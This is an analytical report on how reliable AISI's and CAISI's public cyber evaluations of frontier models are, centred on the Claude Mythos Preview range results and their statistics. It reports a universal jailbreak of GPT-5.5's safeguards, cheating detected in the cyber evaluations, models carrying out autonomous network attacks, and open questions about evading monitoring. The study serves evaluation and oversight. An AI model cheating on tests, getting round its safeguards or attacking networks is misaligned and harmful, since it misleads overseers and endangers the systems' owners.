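# How reliable are AI safety institutes' public security assessments, and how credible is the expertise behind them?

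## What the institutes do and what their security assessments claim

AI safety institutes are government bodies that test advanced AI models and advise on the risks. Britain launched the first, now called the AI Security Institute (AISI), in November 2023. The United States created its own, now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), at about the same time. Both concentrate on frontier models, the most capable at any given time, and much of what they publish concerns computer security. A public security assessment is an institute's published finding on a model's ability to carry out cyber-attacks, the protections against its misuse, or its behaviour during security tests. Ministers, banks and company security teams use these findings to check what developers claim. Some practitioners (people who attack, defend or maintain real computer systems for a living and do not work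 for an AI developer) doubt that the findings show as much as readers think.

### Origins and legal powers

*Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), a policy paper that the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology presented to Parliament, explains why the British government created the institute. The release of ChatGPT had surprised ministers. The companies that built the strongest models did most of the testing themselves, without a common standard, and nobody outside could verify the results. Some questions also required secret knowledge that only a state holds. The government therefore made a temporary team, the Frontier AI Taskforce, permanent and opened it as the AI Safety Institute on 2 November 2023, according to the UK government's *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute*. At that week's summit at Bletchley Park, eleven countries and the leading developers,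 including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, agreed to collaborate on safety evaluations, according to the AI Security Institute.

The founding paper gave the institute three jobs: testing advanced systems, researching AI safety, and passing information between governments, companies and academics. It also specified that the institute would not regulate, designate any system as "safe" or bear responsibility for a decision to release one. AISI can test, advise and publish, but it cannot license a model, delay a launch or compel a company to hand a model over.

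CAISI is similar. It sits inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the federal standards agency, and its staff test models and give advice but have no power to license them. The two institutes agreed in April 2024 to test models jointly, and later that year they examined Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. The AI Security Institute's list of publications also includes their joint assessment, published in July 2026, of the cyber capabilities of Kimi K3, a model anyone can download.

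In November 2024, AISI's director, Ilott, and its chief technology officer, Leung, wrote in *Our First Year* that they welcomed the British government's plan to put the institute on a statutory footing. In 2026, MPs on the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee reported in *Guardrails for growth* that AISI still relies on voluntary cooperation, which guarantees neither access to new models before release nor disclosure of incidents. The committee wants a new regulator, separate from AISI, with power to delay or prohibit deployment. AISI would supply technical evidence, according to the Society for Computers & Law's *Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill*.

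On 19 October 2026 the government tabled an amendment on AI incidents to its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, as reported in Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*. Accounts of its reach differ. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, warned that it would let the government inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, require tests and impose sanctions. Miller, in *Cyber security*, written after a Commons debate on the Bill, described a much narrower power to gather information after an incident caused by loss of control over an AI agent. Neither describes a power for AISI to approve models. In its release *We need to draw a line in the sand*, published after the committee's report, 10 Downing Street still asked companies to be transparent and offered them AISI's help with evaluation.

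### The change of name in 2025

On 14 February 2025 Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, announced that the AI Safety Institute would become the AI Security Institute. Kyle (2025) told the chair of the Commons science committee that the new name better reflected a focus on serious risks with security implications, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyber-attacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. The UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* set out plans for a new criminal misuse team at the institute, which would work with the Home Office. The government also narrowed the institute's remit. GovInsider's *UK pivots from preventive to defensive stance with rebranded AI institute* quotes the government as saying that the institute "will not focus on bias or freedom of speech".

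According to UKAuthority's *AI Safety Institute becomes AI Security Institute*, Kyle nevertheless maintained that the institute's work would not change, and its chair, Ian Hogarth, said the focus had been on security from the start. These claims are only partly right. A year earlier, the AI Safety Institute (2024) had published its own research on bias. In one experiment, a language model advising an imaginary teenager who liked French and History recommended a career in diplomacy 93% of the time when the parents were affluent and 13% when they were less affluent. The new remit left no obvious place for such work. AISI did continue to publish other research on social effects, including studies of persuasion and of voters' use of chatbots. The ministerial statement reproduced by Parallel Parliament (2025) also kept danger from the models themselves on the agenda.

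In its *AI Now statement on the UK AI Safety Institute transition*, the AI Now Institute raised a different objection, that AISI's partnership with the Ministry of Defence's science laboratory was a sign that the government was turning towards military and national security uses of systems that carry their own security risks.

The new name changed little for cyber assessments, because the 2023 founding paper already listed hacking ability and the strength of safeguards among the institute's priorities. The more tangible change came in 2026, when ministers moved AISI from the technology department to the Cabinet Office, at the centre of government. The UK government's *Machinery of government changes fact sheet* sets out the reorganisation.

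### The steps of an assessment

*Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, published by the AI Security Institute (AISI) in October 2024, describes how the institute tests models. AISI cannot test every release, so it picks models that it expects to match or beat the best existing ones, using the computing power that went into training as a rough guide. Before the model arrives, its researchers write down the tests, the scoring rules, the form of the analysis and even the headline statements they expect to make, and the institute approves this plan and a draft report. AISI compares this to preregistration, in which scientists fix a plan before seeing the data. But scientists usually preregister in public, whereas AISI describes review by its own research directors and external advisers, so outside readers cannot tell whether the plan changed. The plan also leaves out the final prompts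 and settings, which testers work out once they have the model.

AISI depends on the developer for pre-deployment access, which lets it test a model before public release. It wants two versions of the model: the one customers will get, and a "helpful only" version without the training that makes a model refuse dangerous requests. It also wants to switch protective filters on and off, train the model further on chosen examples, and see the developer's own test results. These are all requests, and whether they are granted can change for reasons outside AISI's control. In October 2026 AISI resumed testing frontier models after the US administration had blocked access for testing bodies outside the United States, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans*.

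The testers choose among several methods. They can put hundreds of questions to the model and grade the answers automatically. They can ask specialists to spend time probing it, which security people call red teaming. They can run an uplift study, in which some volunteers attempt a task with the model's help and others with ordinary tools such as a search engine. For hacking, AISI relies heavily on agent tests, in which the model operates software tools and takes a long series of actions on its own. Two formats matter most:

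- A capture-the-flag task (CTF) is a hacking exercise in which the solver must exploit a weakness to retrieve a hidden string, the flag. A CTF usually isolates one skill or a few.
- A cyber range is a simulated computer network for attack or defence exercises. AISI has built two for its tests: The Last Ones, a 32-step attack on a corporate network, and Cooling Tower, a seven-step attack on an industrial control system.

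Time limits how much testing any one model receives. In its 2024 account, AISI described three tiers. Light automated tests take a few days to run, or one to two weeks including checks and reporting. If they turn up something worrying, AISI moves to a standard tier with manual work and some red teaming, which takes another week or two. For large jumps in capability, it then moves to several weeks of intensive study. The first tier is the weak point because AISI rates its accuracy as low. If a quick test misses a capability, nothing triggers the slower tests that might have found it, a problem AISI listed as an open scientific question.

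Testers then try to get the model's best performance by improving its prompts, tools and settings, which is called elicitation. A model that fails with a plain prompt may succeed with a better one, a file system to work in and a second try. AISI said in 2024 that it had "a long way to go" before it could claim to get as much out of a model as a well-motivated attacker could. Elicitation can also overstate a model's ability if testers tune their prompts on the same tasks they later score, so AISI uses separate tasks for tuning and scoring. Testers also set a token budget, which limits how much text the model may process and produce in one attempt and serves as a measure of the computing used. (A token is a short word or a piece of one.) AISI reported in 2026 that larger budgets raise success rates on cyber tasks, so a score is hard to interpret if its budget isn't reported.

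Scoring a CTF is simple because a program can check whether the agent has produced the flag. On a range, testers count the steps completed, so the results also record partial progress. Written answers are harder to score; a second language model grades them against a marking scheme written by human experts, and AISI calibrates those grades against human ones. A raw score means little until AISI compares it with a baseline, which may be other models, human experts or novices, depending on the kind of attacker being considered.

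Publication is the last stage and the one outsiders see least of. AISI aims to report to the developer before release. It keeps details of its methods confidential so that nobody can game the tests, and it publishes only some of its results, leaving out proprietary, sensitive and national security material. Ilott and Leung counted 16 models that AISI had evaluated in its first year and said that AISI could not make all the results public. Readers can therefore infer almost nothing when AISI publishes no results for a model. AISI may have found no problem, found one too sensitive to publish, or never tested the model.

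### Capability, safeguards and product safety

Readers of these assessments tend to run together three claims that need different evidence.

The first is about capability, meaning what a model can do when skilled testers push it. The testers may remove the developer's protections, so the result can describe a version of the model that no customer will use. Such a result is useful for judging what could happen if someone might steal the model or strip its protections away, but not for judging what an ordinary subscriber could do with it.

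Capability findings also raise the problem of validity, or how well a test measures what its result is taken to show. AISI cannot let a model attack a real power station to see whether it would succeed, so it uses proxies, and it accepts that it must show they are appropriate. An early study illustrates the problem. Before the 2023 summit, AISI and the security firm Trail of Bits studied whether language models make cyber-attacks easier for novices. Experts split an attack into discrete tasks, scored the models on each, and concluded that models might help novices with a limited number of tasks. But the study had no comparison with people working without a model, as AISI acknowledged, so it relied on expert judgement about novices and did not measure whether any novice improved.

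Claims about safeguards concern the refusal training, filters and monitoring meant to stop harmful use. The natural measure is how much effort an attacker needs to get past them. In another early project, AISI and the company Faculty AI broke a model's safeguards immediately with basic prompting, and more sophisticated techniques took only a couple of hours. A successful attack is stronger evidence than a failed one. If testers spend a week and fail, they have shown only that the safeguards withstood that team for a week, and a more patient or inventive attacker may still succeed.

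Whether a product is safe to use is a separate question, because it depends on more than the model. A bank that gives an AI assistant access to customer accounts needs to know what permissions the assistant has, what data it can reach, who monitors it and what happens when it makes a mistake. Even a model with mediocre hacking skills can do damage if its permissions are set carelessly, and a very capable one may be harmless if its access is tightly restricted. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Safety first?* (2024) criticised AISI's approach on these grounds. It argued that the approach failed to provide appropriate assurance that systems are safe, and that AISI needed statutory powers and tests in specific contexts of use, run with each sector's regulators.

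AISI does not claim to certify that AI systems are safe. In February 2024 it called itself "a secondary check" and gave no warranty that its feedback was accurate. That October it wrote that the science was "too nascent" for independent evaluations to act as certification, by which it meant confident assurance that a particular system is safe. In November Ilott and Leung added that the tests were not "government safety certificates".

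AISI still does not certify, though it is less clear whether its scientists would explain the reason in the same words today. The October 2024 text remains on its website, with a note about the change of name and the sentence on certification intact, but an old page left online is weaker evidence than a new statement. The AI Security Institute's list of publications up to late October 2026 contains no certification scheme, and an entry from July 2026 still includes the phrase "open questions in AI measurement". Certification would need agreed standards, which are still at the proposal stage. 10 Downing Street has promised that AISI will publish details of new international standards for discussion.

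### The Mythos Preview case and five questions

In April 2026, Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, said its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, was too dangerous for general release because it could find and exploit serious software flaws by itself. Anthropic claimed the model had found thousands of severe vulnerabilities, some of them decades old, in every major operating system and web browser. This raised fears of a surge in zero-days, vulnerabilities that a program's maintainers don't know about and so have had no time to fix. Anthropic gave access only to selected technology companies, security firms and infrastructure maintainers, through a programme named Project Glasswing. *That Mythos Moment*, by the law firm Stephenson Harwood, recounts that financial authorities in London and Washington began urgent discussions within days, while the AI researcher Yann LeCun dismissed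 the reaction as "drama". People outside the programme could not run the model, so they could not check whether security justified withholding it. AISI had early access, and others turned to its published evaluation for independent evidence.

How much readers can conclude from such an evaluation depends on what AISI measured, how precisely it measured it, and how realistic the test was. A capability result cannot answer a question about safeguards or about a product. AISI says expert red teaming usually tries each scenario only once, and one attempt cannot show how often the same attack would succeed. Realism depends in particular on whether anyone was defending the simulated network.

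The other two questions are about the testers. Who are they, and do they know enough about real attacks to design a fair test and notice when a result is wrong? And what ties do they have to the developer, given that AISI needs the developer's consent, access to its unreleased model and often its technical advice before the work can start?

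## Hacking challenges and simulated networks: what the controlled tests found

AISI tested Claude Mythos Preview on capture-the-flag tasks (CTFs) and on its two cyber ranges, The Last Ones and Cooling Tower. In April 2026 the model succeeded in roughly three-quarters of its attempts at the hardest CTFs and became the first to finish a range. Within three months OpenAI's models had reached similar scores. But each range result is based on only ten attempts, so chance could have changed it a lot.

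### The April 2026 results

AISI sorts its capture-the-flag challenges into four levels. The easiest suit someone with a technical job but little knowledge of security, such as a data analyst. The other levels correspond to years of security experience: roughly one to three for apprentice, three to ten for practitioner, and more than ten for expert, according to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* AISI reported in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* that Mythos Preview succeeded on expert tasks 73% of the time. Before April 2025, no model could complete any of them.

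The 73% is an average over five runs, with up to 50 million tokens per attempt. It could mean that the model solves about three-quarters of the tasks every time and the rest never, or that it solves every task about three times in four. The difference matters to an attacker because trying again helps only in the second case.

The rise in CTF scores reflects both new abilities and steadier use of old ones. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026), a paper by a team based at AISI, used the results of ten models on 71 CTFs. The models, which included Mythos Preview, were released between April 2025 and April 2026. To exclude lucky one-offs, the team counted a task as within a model's reach only if the model had solved it in at least two of five attempts. Newer models had more tasks within reach and solved those tasks more consistently.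 Both gains were larger on the harder tasks.

The Last Ones requires much more than a CTF does. It simulates a company network of about 20 machines, and the model starts without login credentials. It must find vulnerabilities, steal credentials, move from machine to machine and reach a protected database, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete the test's 32 steps.

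Mythos Preview finished the range in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average. Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released two months earlier, came next with an average of 16 steps but never finished the range. Mythos Preview, Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 each had ten attempts of up to 100 million tokens. Several older models had only five attempts at that budget, so comparisons with them are less reliable.

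Mythos Preview failed on Cooling Tower, the simulated attack on an industrial control system. It got stuck in the ordinary office-computing part of the network, so, as AISI pointed out, the failure doesn't show that the model is bad at attacking industrial equipment.

AISI concluded only that Mythos Preview was "at least capable" of attacking small, weakly defended company systems by itself, once someone had given it network access and told it to attack. The ranges had no active defenders, so AISI would not say whether the model could attack a well-defended system.

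### A newer version of the same model

Anthropic then gave AISI a newer checkpoint (a later saved version) of the same model. AISI reported in May 2026, in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, that this checkpoint finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower, which no model had finished before, in 3 of 10. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts.

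Anthropic also supplied the newer checkpoint to its partners, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations*. Anyone who used the April evaluation to judge what those partners had was therefore relying on results for an older version. Each score applies to a particular version, which the product name doesn't identify. AISI acknowledged that later iterations of the same model can change its estimate of what the best models can do.

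### What ten attempts can show

If a model has a fixed chance of finishing the range on each attempt, three completions in ten suggest a chance of 30%, but many other values could easily have produced the same count. The exact 95% confidence interval, a standard measure of this uncertainty, excludes only values that would make a count that high or that low very unlikely. It runs from about 7% to 65% for 3 of 10 and from about 26% to 88% for 6 of 10, so the two intervals overlap across most of their length.

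The newer checkpoint completed The Last Ones in six of ten attempts and the older one in three of ten, but these counts alone do not show that the newer checkpoint was better. If the nine completions were distributed at random among the twenty attempts, they would split at least this unevenly between the two checkpoints about 37% of the time. Fisher's exact test therefore gives a p-value of 0.37, far above the customary threshold of 0.05. The first completions of Cooling Tower are additional evidence that the newer checkpoint was better.

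In April, Mythos Preview completed 3 of 10 attempts and Claude Opus 4.6 completed none of 10. If the three completions were distributed at random among the twenty attempts, all three would go to the same model about 21% of the time (p ≈ 0.21), so the completions alone don't establish that Mythos Preview was better than its predecessor. The newer checkpoint completed 6 of 10, and the same comparison with Opus 4.6 gives p ≈ 0.01, which is much stronger evidence of a difference.

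A test with ten attempts per model will miss most real differences of this size, so a high p-value doesn't mean that two models are equally good. If one version truly finished the range 30% of the time and another 60%, AISI would need about 40 to 50 attempts with each to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

Fifty range attempts would apparently be affordable for a government institute testing a model that had alarmed financial authorities. According to AISI, an attempt using the full 100 million tokens cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6 at advertised prices, so fifty would cost a little over $4,000. The Decoder reported that Mythos Preview could cost five times as much as an Opus model, which would bring the total to about $21,000. Limited time with an unreleased model may restrict testing more than money does.

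### Why one completion still matters

A few test runs can't reliably measure how often a model succeeds, but they can show that it is able to. The simulated attack has 32 dependent steps, which no one could complete by guessing, so a single genuine completion proves that the model can carry out the whole attack under the test's conditions. A completion achieved by cheating would not prove this, and AISI reported in July 2026 that it had found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations.

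McFadyen and colleagues' rule of two solves is a sensible extra precaution. By that standard, the three completions in April were enough.

Failing every attempt proves much less than succeeding does. A model that finishes the range 10% of the time has about a 35% chance of failing ten attempts in a row. Claude Opus 4.6 failed all ten of its attempts, which is compatible with any true success rate up to about 31%. "No model had done it before" accurately describes AISI's records, but it isn't evidence that earlier models couldn't do it.

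This asymmetry matters for judging risk because an attacker may need only one success. If the true rate is 30% and attempts are independent, five attempts give an 83% chance of at least one completion. If the true rate is 7%, the bottom of the interval, the chance is about 30%. A failed attempt uses up only tokens in a simulation without defenders, but on a real network it might alert someone.

### What the step counts add

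A completion count treats an attempt that stops at step 31 the same as one that stops at step 2. The average number of steps completed captures that difference, so it is usually the better guide to whether one model outperforms another. It can also distinguish between models that never finish. CAISI (2026) reports that Kimi K3 and GLM-5.2, two open-weight models (whose internal parameters anyone can download), averaged 17 and 11 steps on the same range.

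Mythos Preview's published April average of 22 steps over ten attempts makes about 220 steps in total. The three completed attempts account for 96 of them, which leaves about 124 for the other seven, or just under 18 each. Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 16, so when Mythos Preview failed, it got only slightly further than the older model did. Most of its lead came from the three attempts it completed.

That pattern also limits how much confidence we can place in the averages. Three attempts at 32 steps and seven averaging 18 imply a standard deviation of at least 7 steps, even if all seven failures stopped at the same step. If Opus 4.6's attempts varied by the same amount, a t-test comparing the averages of 22 and 16 would give a p-value of about 0.07. If Opus 4.6 had stopped at step 16 every time, the p-value would be about 0.02. Both figures are best cases for Mythos Preview, and a t-test is only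 approximate with data like these, but they are still much stronger evidence of a difference than the 0.21 from the completion counts. AISI's chart shows the lowest and highest attempt for each model, but a proper test would need every individual result, and publishing ten numbers per model would reveal little sensitive information.

Steps also vary in difficulty. One may take a routine command and the next may require a new exploit, so six extra steps could be a large advance or a small one. If one step is especially hard, many attempts will end there, and a model that learns to get past it may gain ten steps at once. AISI also noted that testers can't tell from a stall alone whether the model lacks the hacking skill for that step or has lost track of a long plan.

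### Models tested after Mythos Preview

The next large result came in July 2026 with GPT-5.6 Sol, then OpenAI's flagship. AISI tested it before release, and OpenAI published the findings in its own report on the model, the *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026). GPT-5.6 Sol finished The Last Ones in 7 of 10 attempts. It also scored 95.0% on expert CTFs, so challenges at that level are nearly too easy to tell the best models apart.

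AISI had by then built another range, Doing Life, with 23 steps. AISI rates it as similar in overall difficulty to The Last Ones, but Doing Life has antivirus software on every machine and has old, insecure protocols switched off. GPT-5.6 Sol reached step 21 in 3 of 10 attempts and never finished. The difference between seven completions of The Last Ones and none of Doing Life would rarely occur by chance (p is about 0.003). The added defences may explain it, although the two networks also differ in other ways.

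Later in July, AISI and CAISI jointly tested Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. It finished The Last Ones once in ten attempts. CAISI concluded that the model could attack small, weakly defended company networks, nearly the same wording AISI had used for Mythos Preview in April. That is a fair claim about what is possible, though a single completion would not satisfy McFadyen and colleagues' rule. The average number of steps is a better measure of the gap between Kimi K3, at 17, and the most capable American models, at 28.5.

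The joint test also included ExploitBench, a public set of 41 real vulnerabilities in the engine that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. Kimi K3 never managed to run code of its own choosing on the target, which is the most serious outcome. The leading models did so in about 20 of the 41 cases on average. Luck can't plausibly explain a gap that wide across 41 tasks.

The table lists completions of The Last Ones as AISI, OpenAI and CAISI reported them. The intervals are exact 95% intervals for those counts.

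| Model | Results published | Completions | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | April 2026 | 0 of 10 | 0% to 31% |
| Mythos Preview, first checkpoint | April 2026 | 3 of 10 | 7% to 65% |
| Mythos Preview, newer checkpoint | May 2026 | 6 of 10 | 26% to 88% |
| GPT-5.5 | May and July 2026 | 3 of 10 or 2 of 10 | 7% to 65% or 3% to 56% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July 2026 | 7 of 10 | 35% to 93% |
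| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | 1 of 10 | 0.3% to 45% |

GPT-5.5 has two entries because the sources report different results. AISI's May post on the pace of progress reported 3 completions in 10 attempts. The Decoder, covering AISI's separate evaluation of GPT-5.5, reported 2 in 10, as did OpenAI in July. None of them explains the difference. AISI may have tested another version or run a new set of attempts, or someone may have made a mistake. The difference affects the comparison with GPT-5.6 Sol, where p is about 0.07 if GPT-5.5 finished twice and 0.18 if it finished three times.

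The expert CTF scores have varied by more than that. Mythos Preview scored 73% in April and 68.6% in the GPT-5.5 evaluation. GPT-5.5 scored 71.4% in that evaluation and 85.0% in OpenAI's July report, a rise of almost 14 points for a model with the same name. That is larger than the 10 points separating it from GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI says in general that its comparison figures come from recent snapshots of older models and may differ from earlier reports. Changes in AISI's task set could also contribute. In either case, it is safer to compare two models only within the same report.

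Small gaps within one report also need care. The four expert scores that The Decoder quoted for different models are all consistent with 105 attempts, such as five at each of 21 tasks. If that is the right number, GPT-5.5 beat Mythos Preview by 75 successes to 72, and AISI was right to treat the gap as within the margin of error. OpenAI's July report gives GPT-5.6 Sol's score as 95.0% plus or minus 9.8 points, without defining the margin. A conventional 95% interval would have exactly that margin if the model solved 19 of 20 tasks on every attempt and never solved the other. The upper end would then be above 100%, an impossible score, so the margin is only a rough guide. Repeating the same tasks more often wouldn't shrink it much, so AISI would need more expert tasks.

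The public record on the newest models is thin. AISI's list of posts up to 26 October 2026 has no capability evaluation of GPT-6 Astra, the successor to GPT-5.6 Sol. Its September post on Astra is about unauthorised attacks carried out in simulations. Irregular, a private security firm that helped AISI build its harder CTFs, tested Astra's capability for OpenAI. Its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model solved 86 of 226 challenges based on real systems, against 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol. This suggests another substantial jump, but the result can't be added to AISI's series because the tasks are different. The series for Anthropic's models has a gap because the company kept Mythos 5.1 out of British pre-release testing, as eWeek reported in *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*.

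### How fast the abilities are growing

AISI also tries to measure the pace of change across models, using a time horizon: the length of task a model can handle. AISI assigns each CTF the time a human expert would need, based partly on timed attempts and partly on estimates. It then uses the model's successes and failures to work out how long a task can be before the model's success rate drops below 80%. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released in September 2025, had a horizon of 16 minutes with a budget of 2.5 million tokens per task.

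To get a trend, AISI takes the models that were the most capable at their release and fits an exponential curve to their horizons. If H₀ is the horizon at the start and d is the doubling time in months, the horizon after t months is:

H(t) = H₀ × 2^(t/d)

In November 2025 AISI estimated the horizon's doubling time, d, at 8 months, or growth by a factor of about 2.8 a year. In February 2026 it estimated 4.7 months for the period since late 2024, or a factor of about 5.9 a year. AISI later reported that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 "substantially exceeded" both trends, but said it could not tell whether this was an isolated jump or the start of a faster trend. AISI published only one revised doubling time, although The Decoder wrote that it had revised its estimates upward twice within a few months.

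Going from Sonnet 4.5's 16 minutes to 12 hours, the length of the longest task in the suite, would take about five and a half doublings, or almost 26 months at the February rate. Sonnet 4.5 was not the best hacking model of its time, so a fair starting point would be somewhat higher. Even so, Mythos Preview arrived seven months after Sonnet 4.5 and solved all six of the tasks lasting eight hours or more on every attempt. GPT-5.5 solved five of the six every time, and the sixth every time once AISI removed the token limit.

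Those near-perfect scores also make it impossible to say how far above the trend the two models are. To find the task length at which a model starts to fail, AISI needs tasks that the model fails. Six long tasks with almost no failures give little more than a lower limit, so the upper error bars in AISI's chart are very large. Without the token limit, the success rates are so high that AISI cannot calculate a horizon. Six tasks are also a small sample of what an expert might spend a working day on, and a different six could have been easier or harder for the models.

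The other weakness is the small number of models. Only a handful count as the most capable of their time, and AISI had even fewer for its earlier estimates. To check whether any one model was driving the result, AISI removed each in turn and refitted the curve. The doubling time stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months, or growth by a factor of 5.3 to 7.6 a year, so the trend wasn't produced by one unusual model. But the real uncertainty is wider than this range, because removing a model can't reveal an error common to all of them, such as an unrepresentative set of tasks or a bad estimate of human times. AISI's own estimate fell from 8 months to 4.7 between November and February, a much larger change than removing any single model produced.

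Data from METR, a research non-profit that estimates time horizons for software engineering, give AISI's result some support. AISI calculated from these data that the software engineering horizon had doubled every 4.2 months since late 2024, or every 4 months with Mythos Preview included. METR uses different tasks, so the agreement makes it less likely that AISI's result is a quirk of its own CTFs. The two results aren't fully independent, though, because both organisations measure many of the same companies' models. The evidence is good enough to say that the horizon has been doubling in months rather than years, but not precise enough to distinguish reliably between four months and five. AISI also says that the curve is not a forecast.

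### Results on safeguards

AISI's April post on Mythos Preview reports no results on that model's safeguards, but AISI did test the safeguards on GPT-5.5. Its researchers found a universal jailbreak, a single way around the safeguards that worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had supplied for the test, The Decoder reported. They developed it in six hours. OpenAI then updated the safeguards several times, but a configuration problem prevented AISI from checking whether the final version held, so the test produced no finding about the safeguards OpenAI released.

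The results for open-weight models were worse. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting to develop exploits or attack the simulated network, according to CAISI. Safeguards barely hindered AISI's tests of GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, another Chinese open-weight model. The American models in the Kimi K3 comparison scored higher, but they ran with their system-level protections switched off, so ordinary customers cannot get the same performance. Anyone with enough computing power can get close to the performance Kimi K3 showed in the tests.

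That makes the delay between closed and open models important. AISI found that GLM-5.2 performed about as well on CTFs as the best closed models released four months earlier, and about as well on the ranges as one released nearly seven months earlier. In 2025 the delay was six to ten months. AISI considers the range comparison weaker evidence because it has so few ranges, but only eight of the 70 tasks in the CTF comparison were expert tasks. No open-weight model had matched Mythos Preview when AISI made the estimate, so it cannot show how long defenders have until one does.

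## How far results on simulated networks carry over to real ones

The main objection to AISI's range results is that its simulated networks are easier to attack than most real ones. Every attempt began with the model already inside the network. Nobody defended the network, and the tests did not penalize the model for actions that would set off alarms at a real company. AISI acknowledged these limits in its April 2026 post and restricted its conclusion about Mythos Preview to "small, weakly defended and vulnerable enterprise systems" that an attacker has already entered.

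### What the ranges leave out

An attacker normally has to get into a network first, for example by phishing (sending deceptive messages that trick people into helping, such as by giving up a password). Ghanem (2025), in *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI*, said that AISI's ranges start just after the attacker has got in. He also said that AISI's cyber team was doing fewer studies of phishing because other research had already established the risk well enough.

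This omission matters less than it may seem. In *AI “Watershed Moment” or expensive pen tester?*, a sceptical blog post about the AISI results, Bowley pointed out that the most successful attacks target people, citing the 2025 attacks on the retailers Co-op and M&S and the carmaker JLR. He offered this as a reason to keep the Mythos Preview result in proportion, but targeting people is also how an attacker could reach the point where the range begins.

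Models may also be able to break into networks without human help. Booz Allen's *The Offensive Frontier* reports that 17 of 18 models broke into a test network on their own, though only one carried out the whole attack. Booz Allen is a consultancy that sells cyber-security services, and the result means little unless we know how well the network was defended.

The lack of defenders is a bigger problem. In a company with a security team, monitoring software records unusual logins, and staff can disconnect a machine or cancel a stolen password. A long attack gives them many chances to notice and respond. Suppose that at each of the 32 steps in The Last Ones, defenders had an independent 2% chance of noticing the attack and stopping it. The attacker would get through all 32 steps without being stopped about 52% of the time (0.98³²). With a 5% chance at each step, that falls to 19%. A model that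 finishes the undefended range in 60% of attempts would then finish in about 31% of attempts at the 2% rate and 12% at the 5% rate. These rates are illustrative, and the true ones could be much higher or lower.

The model might also behave differently if noise were penalised. It had no reason to be quiet in AISI's test, so noisy behaviour there wouldn't prove that it can't be stealthy. Ghanem said that a model's ability to avoid monitoring was "probably the first thing" he would want to check when evaluating these risks, but the April results contain no information about it.

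Critics less often mention that AISI arranges the vulnerabilities in its ranges into a chain, so a route to the target always exists. A real network may have no complete route, and an attacker has to explore it without knowing whether there is one. But a badly run network may have several routes, some shorter than AISI's.

### How others described the result

In April AISI referred to "weakly defended" systems, and in May it described its ranges as "small, undefended enterprise networks". The May wording describes the test more accurately, because a company with basic monitoring and one part-time administrator is weakly defended, and AISI's ranges lacked even that much protection.

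Some of the press kept the limits. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Security Institute Advocates Security Best Practices After Mythos Test* quoted AISI's conclusion in full, along with its caveat about well-defended systems. Other outlets were less careful:

- Computing's *Claude Mythos Preview shows “unprecedented” attack capability, warns AI Safety Institute* put a word in quotation marks that doesn't appear in AISI's post.
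- Digital Today, covering the later test of GPT-5.5, told readers that the range simulates real networks "and defenses", which is wrong.
- The Decoder announced in May that a new version of Mythos had cleared all of AISI's attack simulations. That was true, but AISI had only two, neither of them defended.

AISI's leadership also sometimes left out the caveat, at least in press coverage. Computer Weekly's *Cyber experts take an optimistic view of AI-powered hacking* covered a talk by Adam Beaumont, AISI's interim director, who described the 32-step attack and said, "It was a system that hacked." The article mentions that the company network was simulated but not that it was undefended.

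Critics also made mistakes. In *Mythos or mirage*, written for the security company Airbus Protect, Jowers (2026) called a 70% failure rate "catastrophic" for a defensive tool but warned that three successes gave an attacker a cheap way in. That is a fair reading of the numbers, but Jowers also credited AISI with showing that the model had found a 27-year-old flaw in the OpenBSD operating system and several in the Firefox browser. Both findings are claims by Anthropic, and neither appears in AISI's post. Someone who read only Jowers would think that a government body had verified some of Anthropic's most alarming claims. Jowers also wrote that human experts had nudged the model through the ranges, whereas AISI describes the attacks as autonomous.

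Epoch AI's wider review in June, *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped?*, described the capabilities Anthropic claimed as a massive leap forward, if real, and also set out the sceptics' case. One sceptical argument is that GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on a range of cyber tests, yet its launch didn't lead to a catastrophe. This counts against the idea that a high test score immediately leads to a wave of successful attacks. But it isn't strong evidence that the model is harmless, because OpenAI released GPT-5.5 with safeguards, only weeks had passed, and victims may not know that an attacker used AI.

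### Whether a human expert would be cheaper

Bowley also argued that a human expert would be cheaper than Mythos Preview, more reliable and at least as quick, though he presented his sums as rough. He started from AISI's research paper on the ranges, in which the best attempt by Claude Opus 4.6 cost about $80, took around ten hours and completed 22 of the 32 steps. Mythos Preview costs five times as much per token, which would make the attempt $400. Allowing for the extra tokens that the later, harder steps would probably need, he estimated about $880 a run. With three successes in ten attempts, an attacker needs three or four runs to expect one success, so each success costs $2,900–3,500. A human expert working for 14 hours at British rates of $125–190 an hour would cost $1,750–2,625.

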